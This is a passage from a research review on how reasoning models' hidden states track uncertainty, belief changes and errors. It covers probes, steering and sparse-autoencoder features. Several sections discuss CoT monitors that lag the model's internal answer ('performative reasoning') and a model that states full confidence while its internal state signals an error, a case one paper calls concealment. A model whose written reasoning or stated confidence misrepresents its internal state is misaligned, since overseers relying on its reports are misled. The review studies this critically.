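The researchers give each chain a single score by multiplying the length of $s_t$ at the marker that ends the reasoning by the average next-token entropy over the reasoning, so the score does not use the token-by-token map. They tested this score on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks.

Response length was a serious confound. Token count alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.71 for the U-Space score. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison among responses of similar length, where the AUROC fell to 0.52 for token count and 0.69 for the U-Space score. The next table gives the length-matched AUROC for each model. The researchers trained the probes on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark and used another 256 to choose their settings.

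| Method | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' probe, same benchmark | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues' probe, other benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Difference-of-means probe, same benchmark | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Difference-of-means probe, other benchmarks | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Average entropy, no training | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| U-Space score, no training | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

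The trained probe is clearly better when labelled examples from the target benchmark are available. Otherwise, U-Space is the safer choice, although it outperforms average entropy by only 2 to 6 points. The trained probe's poor transfer on Gemma 4 is partly a technical failure. The version trained on trivia scored exactly 0.50 on each of the other benchmarks, which suggests it gave every response there the same score.

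The U-Space score captures more than the number of doubt words in the reasoning. Counting those words gave a length-matched AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59, and U-Space worked just as well on the 77 per cent of Gemma 4's chains that contained none.

Another test shows that the text of a chain can easily distort average entropy. The researchers gave Gemma 4 short factual questions and inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) as the reasoning before the same fixed answer. Average entropy drifted towards the very low value of the counting. The U-Space reading at the end of the reasoning changed a little and then levelled off.

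Adding one of the four directions to Qwen3.5's hidden states made the model write hesitant answers to simple questions. These are selected examples, so they show that the directions can influence the text but not how reliably they do so.

### Do hidden states encode the paths not taken?

Researchers can measure how uncertain a chain's final answer is at a given token by sampling many continuations, or rollouts, from that token and counting their final answers. Suppose a model has written "4 × 17 =" for the pencil question, and six of ten continuations end in 73 and four in 63. The entropy over answers is 0.97 bits. If the model then writes "58", nine of ten continuations might end in 63 and one in 73, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. Because it changes the most likely answer, "58" is called a forking token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found such tokens in GPT-3.5's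 output, where a single token could take the model from low to high confidence in an answer.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states contain this distribution of possible answers in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025). They estimated the distribution by resampling and trained linear probes to predict it from the hidden state at each point in the chain. The probes succeeded, and the researchers conclude that models implicitly represent the space of possible paths.

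That conclusion needs a control, because the text written so far also narrows down the possible answers. Anyone who reads "4 × 17 = 58" can guess that 63 is likely, and a probe on the hidden states of a different model that had read the same text could predict it too. If a probe on the model that wrote the chain predicts its answers better than a probe on another model does, the first model's hidden states contain information about its own tendencies that is harder to get from the text alone. If both probes do equally well, they may only be using information from the text.

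In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), linear probes predicted how likely a model was to behave in a certain way later in its output. They were more accurate than random guesses and than always predicting the average, but neither baseline uses the text, so these comparisons don't show whether the probes capture anything that the text doesn't. The features that predicted a future behaviour differed from those that detected a behaviour after it had happened, so a direction found by looking at past behaviour may predict future behaviour poorly.

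Zur and colleagues also steered the model towards particular answers with difference-of-means directions. Steering worked best at tokens where the distribution of answers was still wide. They take this to mean that interventions are most effective before the model has committed to an answer.

Some of this pattern would appear even if steering had the same internal effect everywhere. Lowering an answer's log odds by 1 takes its probability from 0.50 to 0.27, but only from 0.95 to 0.87. The first drop is about three times as large because the starting probability is closer to one half. Measuring the effect in log odds would show whether steering also has a smaller internal effect on committed models.

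### Why a written chain inflates an answer's probability

The probability a model gives its answer after a chain of thought depends on the chain that it happened to write. For a question $x$, a chain $r$ and an answer $y$, the overall probability of the answer is an average over all possible chains:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model works out 4 × 17 as 68 in 60 per cent of its reasoning chains and as 58 in the other 40 per cent. It then adds 5 and almost always copies the result correctly.

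| Chain | Chance of this chain | Final answer | Probability of the answer, given the chain | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 17 = 68. 68 + 5 = 73. | 0.60 | 73 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 4 × 17 = 58. 58 + 5 = 63. | 0.40 | 63 | 0.99 | No |

If the model writes the second chain, it gives 63 a probability of 0.99, although 63 is wrong and the model would reach it in only about 40 per cent of its attempts. The 0.99 reflects the answer's consistency with the chain, not its correctness. Right and wrong answers both get 0.99, so the AUROC of this score is 0.5.

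Sampling several chains makes the uncertainty visible again, since about six in ten answers would be 73. But agreement between samples can also differ from the probability of being right. If the model made the same multiplication mistake in 90 per cent of its chains, most samples would give the same wrong answer, 63.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found this inflation in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call it implicit answer conditioning. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if a confidence score ranks all right answers above all wrong ones and 0 if the ranking is random. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of math problems with images.

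| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by self-judgement | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate, but the probability it assigned to its answer became nearly useless for spotting mistakes. This probability rose with the number of times the answer had already appeared in the chain, even when the answer was wrong. Chain length did not cause the inflated confidence, since longer chains went with lower confidence.

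To test this explanation, the researchers took 3,900 responses from Qwen3-VL-8B to general-knowledge questions about images and replaced every mention of the final answer in the reasoning with a placeholder. They then recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model achieved without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers did not change, so the improvement can't come from better accuracy.

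As a chain of reasoning converges on an answer, that answer becomes more probable whether it is right or wrong. This may explain why Grünefeld and colleagues found that, for all five models on GSM8K, curves of uncertainty about the final answer predicted correctness less well than curves of uncertainty about the next token.

### Does longer reasoning make stated confidence more reliable?

Podolak and Verma (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Read Your Own Mind*, finding that reasoning made a model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They asked DeepSeek R1-32B, a distilled reasoning model, 270 factual and mathematical questions and had it state its confidence as a percentage. When the model had to answer immediately, its ratings were barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers (AUROC 0.56). With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC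 rose to 0.80. The average rating stayed near 95 per cent for right answers but fell to about 80 per cent for wrong ones. On factual questions, the ratings kept getting better at identifying wrong answers as reasoning grew longer, even though accuracy did not improve.

The researchers suggest that reasoning helps R1 rate its confidence by putting alternative answers into the text, and that the model has no hidden confidence estimate to report. To support this, they gave R1's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and used the spread of its predictions about the final answer as a confidence score. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score identified wrong answers almost as well as R1's own ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85.

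The experiment shows that the text contains enough information for a good rating, but it doesn't rule out that R1 also uses another source. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often marked different answers as doubtful. A poor rating also doesn't prove that the information is missing from the hidden states. In Gemma 3, researchers found confidence information stored right after a short answer.

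The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly measure different things. The probability of an answer after a chain reflects what the chain concluded. Stated confidence can also reflect the steps before the conclusion, such as two candidate answers or a calculation that gave a different result the second time. Both studies also found that sampling several answers gives a good measure of uncertainty. In Podolak and Verma's comparison, the spread of ten short answers had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence using about the same number of tokens.

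Podolak and Verma's results still conflict with those of Welch and colleagues, who found that self-judgement ranked answers less well on all four datasets in the model trained to reason than in the ordinary version. Different starting points may explain part of the conflict. R1 learned to write long chains before answering, so answering immediately is unusual for it, and its ratings had a lot of room to improve from 0.56. The ordinary Qwen3-VL judged its answers fairly well without any reasoning. The comparisons also differ in design, since Podolak and Verma varied the amount of reasoning within one model, while Welch and colleagues compared two differently trained models. Varying the length of reasoning in Qwen3-VL's reasoning version, and asking it for both a percentage and a yes-or-no verdict, would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training.

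## When a model writes "Wait", has anything changed inside?

Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with words like "Wait", "Hmm" or "Actually". Such a word could mark a real change of belief, with the model's probability moving from one answer to another at about that point. It could also be a habit of style. The reasoning chains that training rewards or copies often contain these words, so a model could learn to write them whether or not its answer is in doubt. The evidence so far suggests that the words are more common when a model is unsure, but are a poor guide to when its answer changes.

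### Tracking the answer behind the text

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning. The researchers cut each chain at many points and used three methods to predict the model's final answer from the part before the cut:

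1. An attention probe reads one layer's hidden states at all the tokens so far. It learns how much weight to give each token, combines the weighted states and predicts one of the four options.
2. In forced answering, the researchers end the reasoning at the cut and make the model answer at once. They then read the probabilities it gives to the four letters.
3. A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the text. Its instructions are to name the option the model seems to be heading for, without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign.

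If the probe and forced answering predict the final answer well before the monitor does, the model already favours an answer that is not yet evident in its text. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

The probe has to draw on many tokens because the favoured answer is not readable at every token. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe's accuracy averaged 88 per cent over the whole chain, compared with 32 per cent for a linear probe on a single token and 28 per cent for an attention probe trained on random labels.

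On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering did well from the start of the chain, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. On an easy question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90 per cent before the reasoning began, but DeepSeek-R1 still went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's top answer changed at about the point where the model noted a difference between Python 2 and Python 3.

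To measure this contrast, the researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rises. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 1 over a chain and the monitor's rises from 0.1 to 1, the rises are 0.2 and 0.9, and the difference is 0.7. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two averages were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227. The difference would be zero if the probe stayed a constant distance ahead of the monitor, so a value near zero does not mean that the text reveals the answer as soon as the model favours it.

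The gap on easy questions is good evidence that the text lags behind the model's internal state, although the monitor's instruction to be cautious probably widens the gap. The gap is weaker evidence that the rest of the chain is only for show. A model that is fairly sure of its answer could properly check it and find it correct, and the probe's reading would stay the same. Researchers would have to look at cases where the first answer was wrong to find out whether the check was real.

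The probe's average accuracy on MMLU-Redux also rose with model size, from 55 per cent for the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to 73 per cent for the one with 32 billion. Larger models probably recall more of the answers without having to work them out.

Because the probe's confidence was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1, the researchers could use it to stop a chain early. The abstract gives savings of up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. In the detailed results, however, stopping at 95 per cent confidence saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80 per cent confidence saved 50 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Both thresholds kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy, so a model that was right 90 per cent of the time would drop to about 87 per cent. This probe stops a chain when the model's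 choice looks settled, even if that choice is wrong, whereas the correctness probe of Zhang and colleagues stops it when an answer looks right.

### Do reversals occur only when the model is unsure?

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini label turning points in the text, such as backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They counted a chain as high-confidence if the probe gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 90 per cent throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 chains were high-confidence. These had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the other chains. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 in high-confidence chains and 0.096 in the others.

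The abstract states that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but by these rates they are only about twice as common outside the high-confidence group as inside it. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038, which implies, if all these rates are pooled over steps, that the high-confidence chains contain roughly 28 per cent of the steps and 15 per cent of the turning points. The other chains need not contain a large shift, since a single dip from 91 to 89 per cent is enough to exclude a chain from the high-confidence group.

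If a change of belief produces the word "Wait", the two should also occur close together. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the probe's highest probability changed by at least 20 percentage points from one step to the next, and for turning points within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change as in stretches without one. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points seemed to come before the changes instead, and other window sizes and thresholds gave substantially different results. They conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between the changes and the turning points.

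Some of this inconsistency may come from mixing different uses of the same word. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), a "wait" that comes before a jump in the answer's probability tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, as in "Wait, but in this case", while one that comes after the jump tends to double-check a solution the model has already reached. Averaging over both uses would show no clear order between the word and the jump.

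Even if the probe's output changed at nearly the same time as the model wrote "Wait", the timing would not establish the cause. A change of belief could lead the model to write "Wait", but writing "Wait" could also lead it to consider another answer. A hard question could also produce both unstable probabilities and hesitant language without either causing the other. Researchers could test this by inserting or deleting "Wait" and measuring how the probe's output changes, or by steering the model towards another answer and counting how often it then writes "Wait".

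### Does a change of course improve the answer?

If these words marked successful self-correction, chains that contain them would be correct more often than other attempts at the same problem. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, using more than a million chains from models they had trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labelled a chain as containing a shift only if it had both a verbal cue, such as "wait", and a change of strategy. 6.3 per cent of the chains met both conditions. The table gives the results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

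| Task | Chains with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Over all three tasks, accuracy was 2.6 per cent with a shift and 16.4 per cent without one. This comparison is misleading because about 83 per cent of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The results for mathematics are more informative. There, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower with a shift, even when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared chains for the same problem. The same analysis showed no clear effect for crosswords.

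A model may change course mainly in chains that have already gone wrong and would often fail anyway, so the drop in mathematics doesn't show that changing course does harm. The relationship between uncertainty and shifts also varies by task. Higher average entropy went with more shifts in crosswords and Rush Hour but fewer in mathematics.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to reconsider on its own. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reran each problem with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", the small model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. About 50,600 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Rerunning the problems without the instruction would show how much of the gain comes from the instruction.

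Final accuracy is a crude test of whether something changed inside the model. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that "Wait" may fail to predict a correction because the word is unreliable or because the model lacks a way to correct itself. In the second case, "Wait" could reflect real doubt without improving the answer. *AhaPro* (2026) describes reasoning chains in which a model reaches a better intermediate state and then loses it.

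Some written checks have little influence on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues slightly altered the numbers in the earlier part of a reasoning chain but left a correct self-verification step unchanged. The model sometimes followed this step and kept its original answer, but at other times it ignored the step and gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers. An ignored step is decorative, meaning the answer does not depend on it, but the test does not show whether the model was uncertain when it wrote the step.

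### A backtracking direction from the base model

Steering experiments can test causes more directly. Ward and colleagues ran theirs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The reasoning model wrote 300 reasoning chains, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on these chains and computed a difference-of-means direction for each by comparing its average state shortly before backtracking with its overall average state.

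The best states for computing the direction came from layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked. This is usually around the start of the previous sentence, before any "Wait" appears. When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the reasoning model, the share of words such as "wait" and "hmm" in its output rose sharply. The base model's direction worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

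The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. According to the logit lens, the base model's direction does not directly promote words like "wait". Directions from later layers do, but they are less effective for steering. This counts against the idea that steering merely inserts such words.

Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept that fine-tuning taught the reasoning model to use as a cue for backtracking. The base model was processing text that the reasoning model had written, so the concept could be something already apparent in the sentence before a reversal, such as a tentative claim. Pretraining could teach a model to recognise tentative claims without teaching it to reconsider them.

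Raising the probability of keywords associated with backtracking is also a weak way to produce it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compared this method with adding a single sparse autoencoder feature to two 8-billion-parameter models. Language models judged that the altered text showed more explicit backtracking than the original in 69 to 81 per cent of cases with the feature, compared with only 29 to 40 per cent with the keywords. However, the feature came from the last layer, where it can affect the text only by changing the scores of candidates for the next token. The result shows that backtracking takes a broader pattern of word choice than a few keywords, but it doesn't show that the feature represents doubt.

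### Features that appear only after reasoning training

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with that of Ward and colleagues. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the same reasoning model. To find features related to reflection, they chose ten words that are typical of its reasoning and scored each feature $i$ by

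$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average activation within a few tokens of these words, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. The factor $H_i$ is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. The researchers inspected the top 200 features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

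They then asked whether these features exist before reasoning training. They trained another autoencoder on the base model with ordinary text, then continued its training in stages, switching to reasoning text, to the reasoning model, or to both. They counted one of the original features as present if any feature in the new autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
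|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning chains | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning chains | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of the stages |

Both findings could be true, because the researchers looked for different things. Ward and colleagues found something in layer 10 of the base model that triggers backtracking only in the reasoning model. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed how the later layers respond to it, and the features in layer 19 could be part of that new response.

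The test for presence can also miss a direction that the base model does have. If a direction is an equal mixture of $k$ autoencoder features at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity to each of them is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. A mixture of three would count as absent even though the autoencoder could reconstruct it perfectly. The base and reasoning versions of the backtracking direction, with a similarity of 0.74, would only just pass. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold can produce such errors. The last row of the table shows that the test missed at least 40 per cent of the features even with the right model and the right kind of text.

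In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on layer 15 of the same pair of models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one set of features for two models. They picked the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most. Both groups contained many features that the two models share and some that belong mainly to the reasoning model.

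In steering tests on a single prompt, some features that lower the probability of "wait" made the model start again or express uncertainty, while several that raise it only made the model repeat "wait" over and over. The internal state before the word can evidently affect how the reasoning continues, but a feature that makes the word more likely doesn't necessarily make the model reflect.

### Do the features respond to reflection or to its vocabulary?

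Galichin and colleagues offer steering as evidence that their features matter for reasoning. They tested ten features on three benchmarks, and seven gave consistent improvements. The best result on MATH-500 was a rise from 93.2 to 95.4 per cent, or 11 more problems out of 500. But they had chosen nine of the ten features because they did well on MATH-500, so chance probably accounts for some of the gain. The largest improvement on AIME 2024, from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, was four problems out of 30.

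In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues argue that many supposed reasoning features detect only the vocabulary of reasoning. They selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text noticeably activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features.

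For the remaining features, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples for up to ten rounds. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature no longer activated. None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

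Ma and colleagues also show why an autoencoder may prefer such cues. In their simplified model, the autoencoder describes a hidden state $h$ by minimising

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

If the features are at right angles, the penalty reduces each feature's activation by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if it was smaller than that. Suppose $\lambda = 0.4$, a recurring word like "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction, and reasoning content contributes 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The two contributions have the same length as vectors, but the word keeps an activation of 0.8 while the reasoning content's activations all become zero.

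These results don't directly refute the findings about the 46 features. Ma and colleagues selected their own candidates from that study's autoencoder, and 59 to 77 per cent of those responded to inserted tokens. Their standard is also strict, since a feature fails if a determined search finds a few exceptions. They also note that reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss. But Galichin and colleagues chose the 46 features for being active near ten particular words, so it would make sense to run the same tests on them.

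### Does reasoning training create these mechanisms or redirect them?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a reasoning model by steering its base model. They used a very small autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, and trained a steering direction in the base model for each kind. The base model then generated the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever their predictions for the next token differed, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which direction to add.

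If the steered base model performs like the reasoning model, training may mainly have taught the model when to use abilities it already had. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for four pairs of base and reasoning models. The last column shows how much of the gap between them steering closed.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
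| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1's chains | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation of R1's chains | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Over three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for the four distilled ones. The contrast between the two 32-billion-parameter models is especially useful because they started from the same base model and had similar gaps. Steering in random directions closed none of the gap, and choosing the kind of sentence at random closed only 20 to 28 per cent, so arbitrary disturbances to the model do not explain the success.

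Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly redirects existing mechanisms, while imitation also adds new ones. The target-reading heads that Lee and colleagues found before reinforcement learning fit the first half of this conclusion. But the steered model is not the base model alone, because the reasoning model determines when and how to intervene. The low figures for distilled models could also mean that the steering directions were too simple to capture what those models had learned.

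Ward and colleagues and Galichin and colleagues both studied the pair in the last row. Its result suggests that the fine-tuned model inherited the backtracking direction, while the rest of the mechanism came from fine-tuning. The balance between inherited and new parts might be quite different in a model trained only by reinforcement learning.

### Reversals without words

Some models reason without writing anything, so a reversal in them cannot be a habit of style. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Instead of producing a chain of thought, it passes its hidden state through the same four layers again and again:

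$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}(C(h_i))$$

Here $R$ is the repeated block and $C$ is the final part of the network, which turns the state into probabilities. Training varied the number of repetitions at random, so $C$ learned to produce an answer after any number of them. Each $p_i$ is therefore the model's real output at that point, whereas the logit lens only approximates what a middle layer holds.

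Cui and Ye ran the model for 30 repetitions on 260 multiple-choice questions, with the options in 25 different orders. They counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three repetitions in a row, but a different answer later did so too and became the final choice. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

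In 72 per cent of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. It abandoned the second closest in 22 per cent and the least close in 6 per cent. Cui and Ye compare the 72 per cent with a chance rate of 25 per cent. With three wrong options the chance rate should be 33 per cent, but the preference is still clear. The model switched to the correct answer in 52 per cent of the reversals and to another wrong answer in the rest.

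Cases with a reversal were 34 per cent more accurate than cases without one. If that difference is relative, about 39 per cent of the cases without a reversal ended in the right answer. The model also needed fewer repetitions when the wrong options were obviously unrelated to the question. According to the abstract, unrelated options shortened the search by 54 per cent. In the detailed results, however, plausible options lengthened it by 54 per cent, which means the search with unrelated options was about 35 per cent shorter.

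These reversals show that a model's leading answer can change without any words prompting it. This can happen without the model detecting an error. Early repetitions may favour "fish" because the association with "starfish" is quick to compute, and "echinoderm" may take over once the slower recall of the fact finishes. An experiment could distinguish error detection from slow recall by replacing a late, correct state with one that favours a wrong answer and checking whether further repetitions restore the right one.

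## Does the model use its internal error signals?

A hidden state can predict an error without affecting what the model writes next. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* argues that error signals are generally "diagnostic, not causal", because four attempts at repair failed. That conclusion is too strong, since other experiments have changed what models do by changing their internal confidence. The four failures mainly show that detecting an error is not enough to fix it.

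### A signal that the model does not report

The researchers had nine models solve competition mathematics problems in numbered steps. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the hidden states at the last token of each of 100 solutions. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was 0.82 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

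The probes for other models did less well on new problems, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.98 for a 72-billion-parameter model, comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the 100 solutions and tests on the rest. Cross-validation can overstate how well a probe does on new problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 on new problems.

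The model's stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong solutions, averaging 4.87 out of 5 when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. In one problem, 52 cows give 260 litres of milk a day, and the model had to find the weekly total. It multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe's estimated probability of an error was 0.93.

The paper describes this as concealment because the error signal seemed to be missing from the text. At the first step, the AUROC was 0.79 from hidden states and 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text of that step. But the text classifier was a weak baseline. It counted words, giving more weight to rare ones, and ignored their order. It could detect the number 30 in the milk problem but could not take into account that a week has seven days. A language model given the same text might close much of the gap.

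The 0.95 and the 0.79 also come from different samples. The first-step result of 0.79 comes from 89 solutions, and a probe of the complete solution reached only 0.80 on those. The signal was therefore almost as strong after one step as at the end, as expected if it reflected problem difficulty.

To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, this would give an AUROC of about 0.65. So the probe picks up something about the particular attempt, but much less than the 0.95 suggests. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations.

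### Four attempts at repair

The table shows accuracy in each experiment for two Qwen2.5 models. The starting points differ because the experiments used different sets of problems.

| Attempt | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Steer against the error direction, strongest setting | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Pick one of 12 solutions: at random / by probe / by majority vote | 56% / 62% / 75% | 72% / 70% / 75% |
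| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Ask it to revise only the wrong solutions | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Blend in half of a hidden state from a correct solution | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, on the same problems as the blend | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

The steering experiment had a flaw in its design. With $\hat{w}$ as the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the researchers changed each hidden state to

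$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the method removes the state's component along the error direction. At $\alpha = 8$, the strongest setting, it multiplies that component by −7. A component of 2 becomes −14, as intended, but a component of −1 becomes +7, so the method pushes some states that started on the non-error side towards error. Adding the same vector to every state would be a better test.

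Using the probe to pick a solution or to decide when to ask for a revision does not change the models' hidden states, so these experiments can't show whether the signal has a causal role. They do show that the probe is poor at ranking attempts at the same problem and that the models are poor at revising. Even when the true answers determined which solutions to revise, accuracy rose by only one point, so a perfect error signal would not have helped much.

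Blending the 3B model's state with one from a correct solution did more harm than replacing the state entirely, which left the model at 35 per cent. If the transferred information caused the harm, replacing the whole state should have been at least as harmful as blending in half. The average of two states from different texts probably resembles neither, which may explain the result.

Subtracting the error direction, the gentlest intervention, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent at both strengths the researchers tried. This is weak evidence of success, because all of the 7B model's percentages in this experiment fit a sample of 15 problems, which would mean it solved seven problems instead of five.

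Researchers would also need to compare the rise with the effect of steering in random directions. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), hidden states separated neatly by supposed mode of reasoning, but steering along the separating direction had no more effect than steering by the same amount in random directions (p = 0.286).

All four experiments measured only whether the final answer was right. A model could use an error signal to recheck its work or delay its answer and still get the answer wrong, and these experiments would not detect that use.

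### Confidence and the decision to stop

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats a probe's result as evidence only about timing unless a successful intervention supports it. Several interventions on confidence and checking have succeeded when researchers measured behaviour instead of accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma abstained by steering its confidence, and Lee and colleagues made their CountDown model reject correct solutions by disabling three attention heads.

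Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in long reasoning chains, in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models at "answer proposals", sentences in which the model reaches an answer and could stop. The models averaged about eight proposals per chain, but about 87 per cent of chains contained only one distinct answer.

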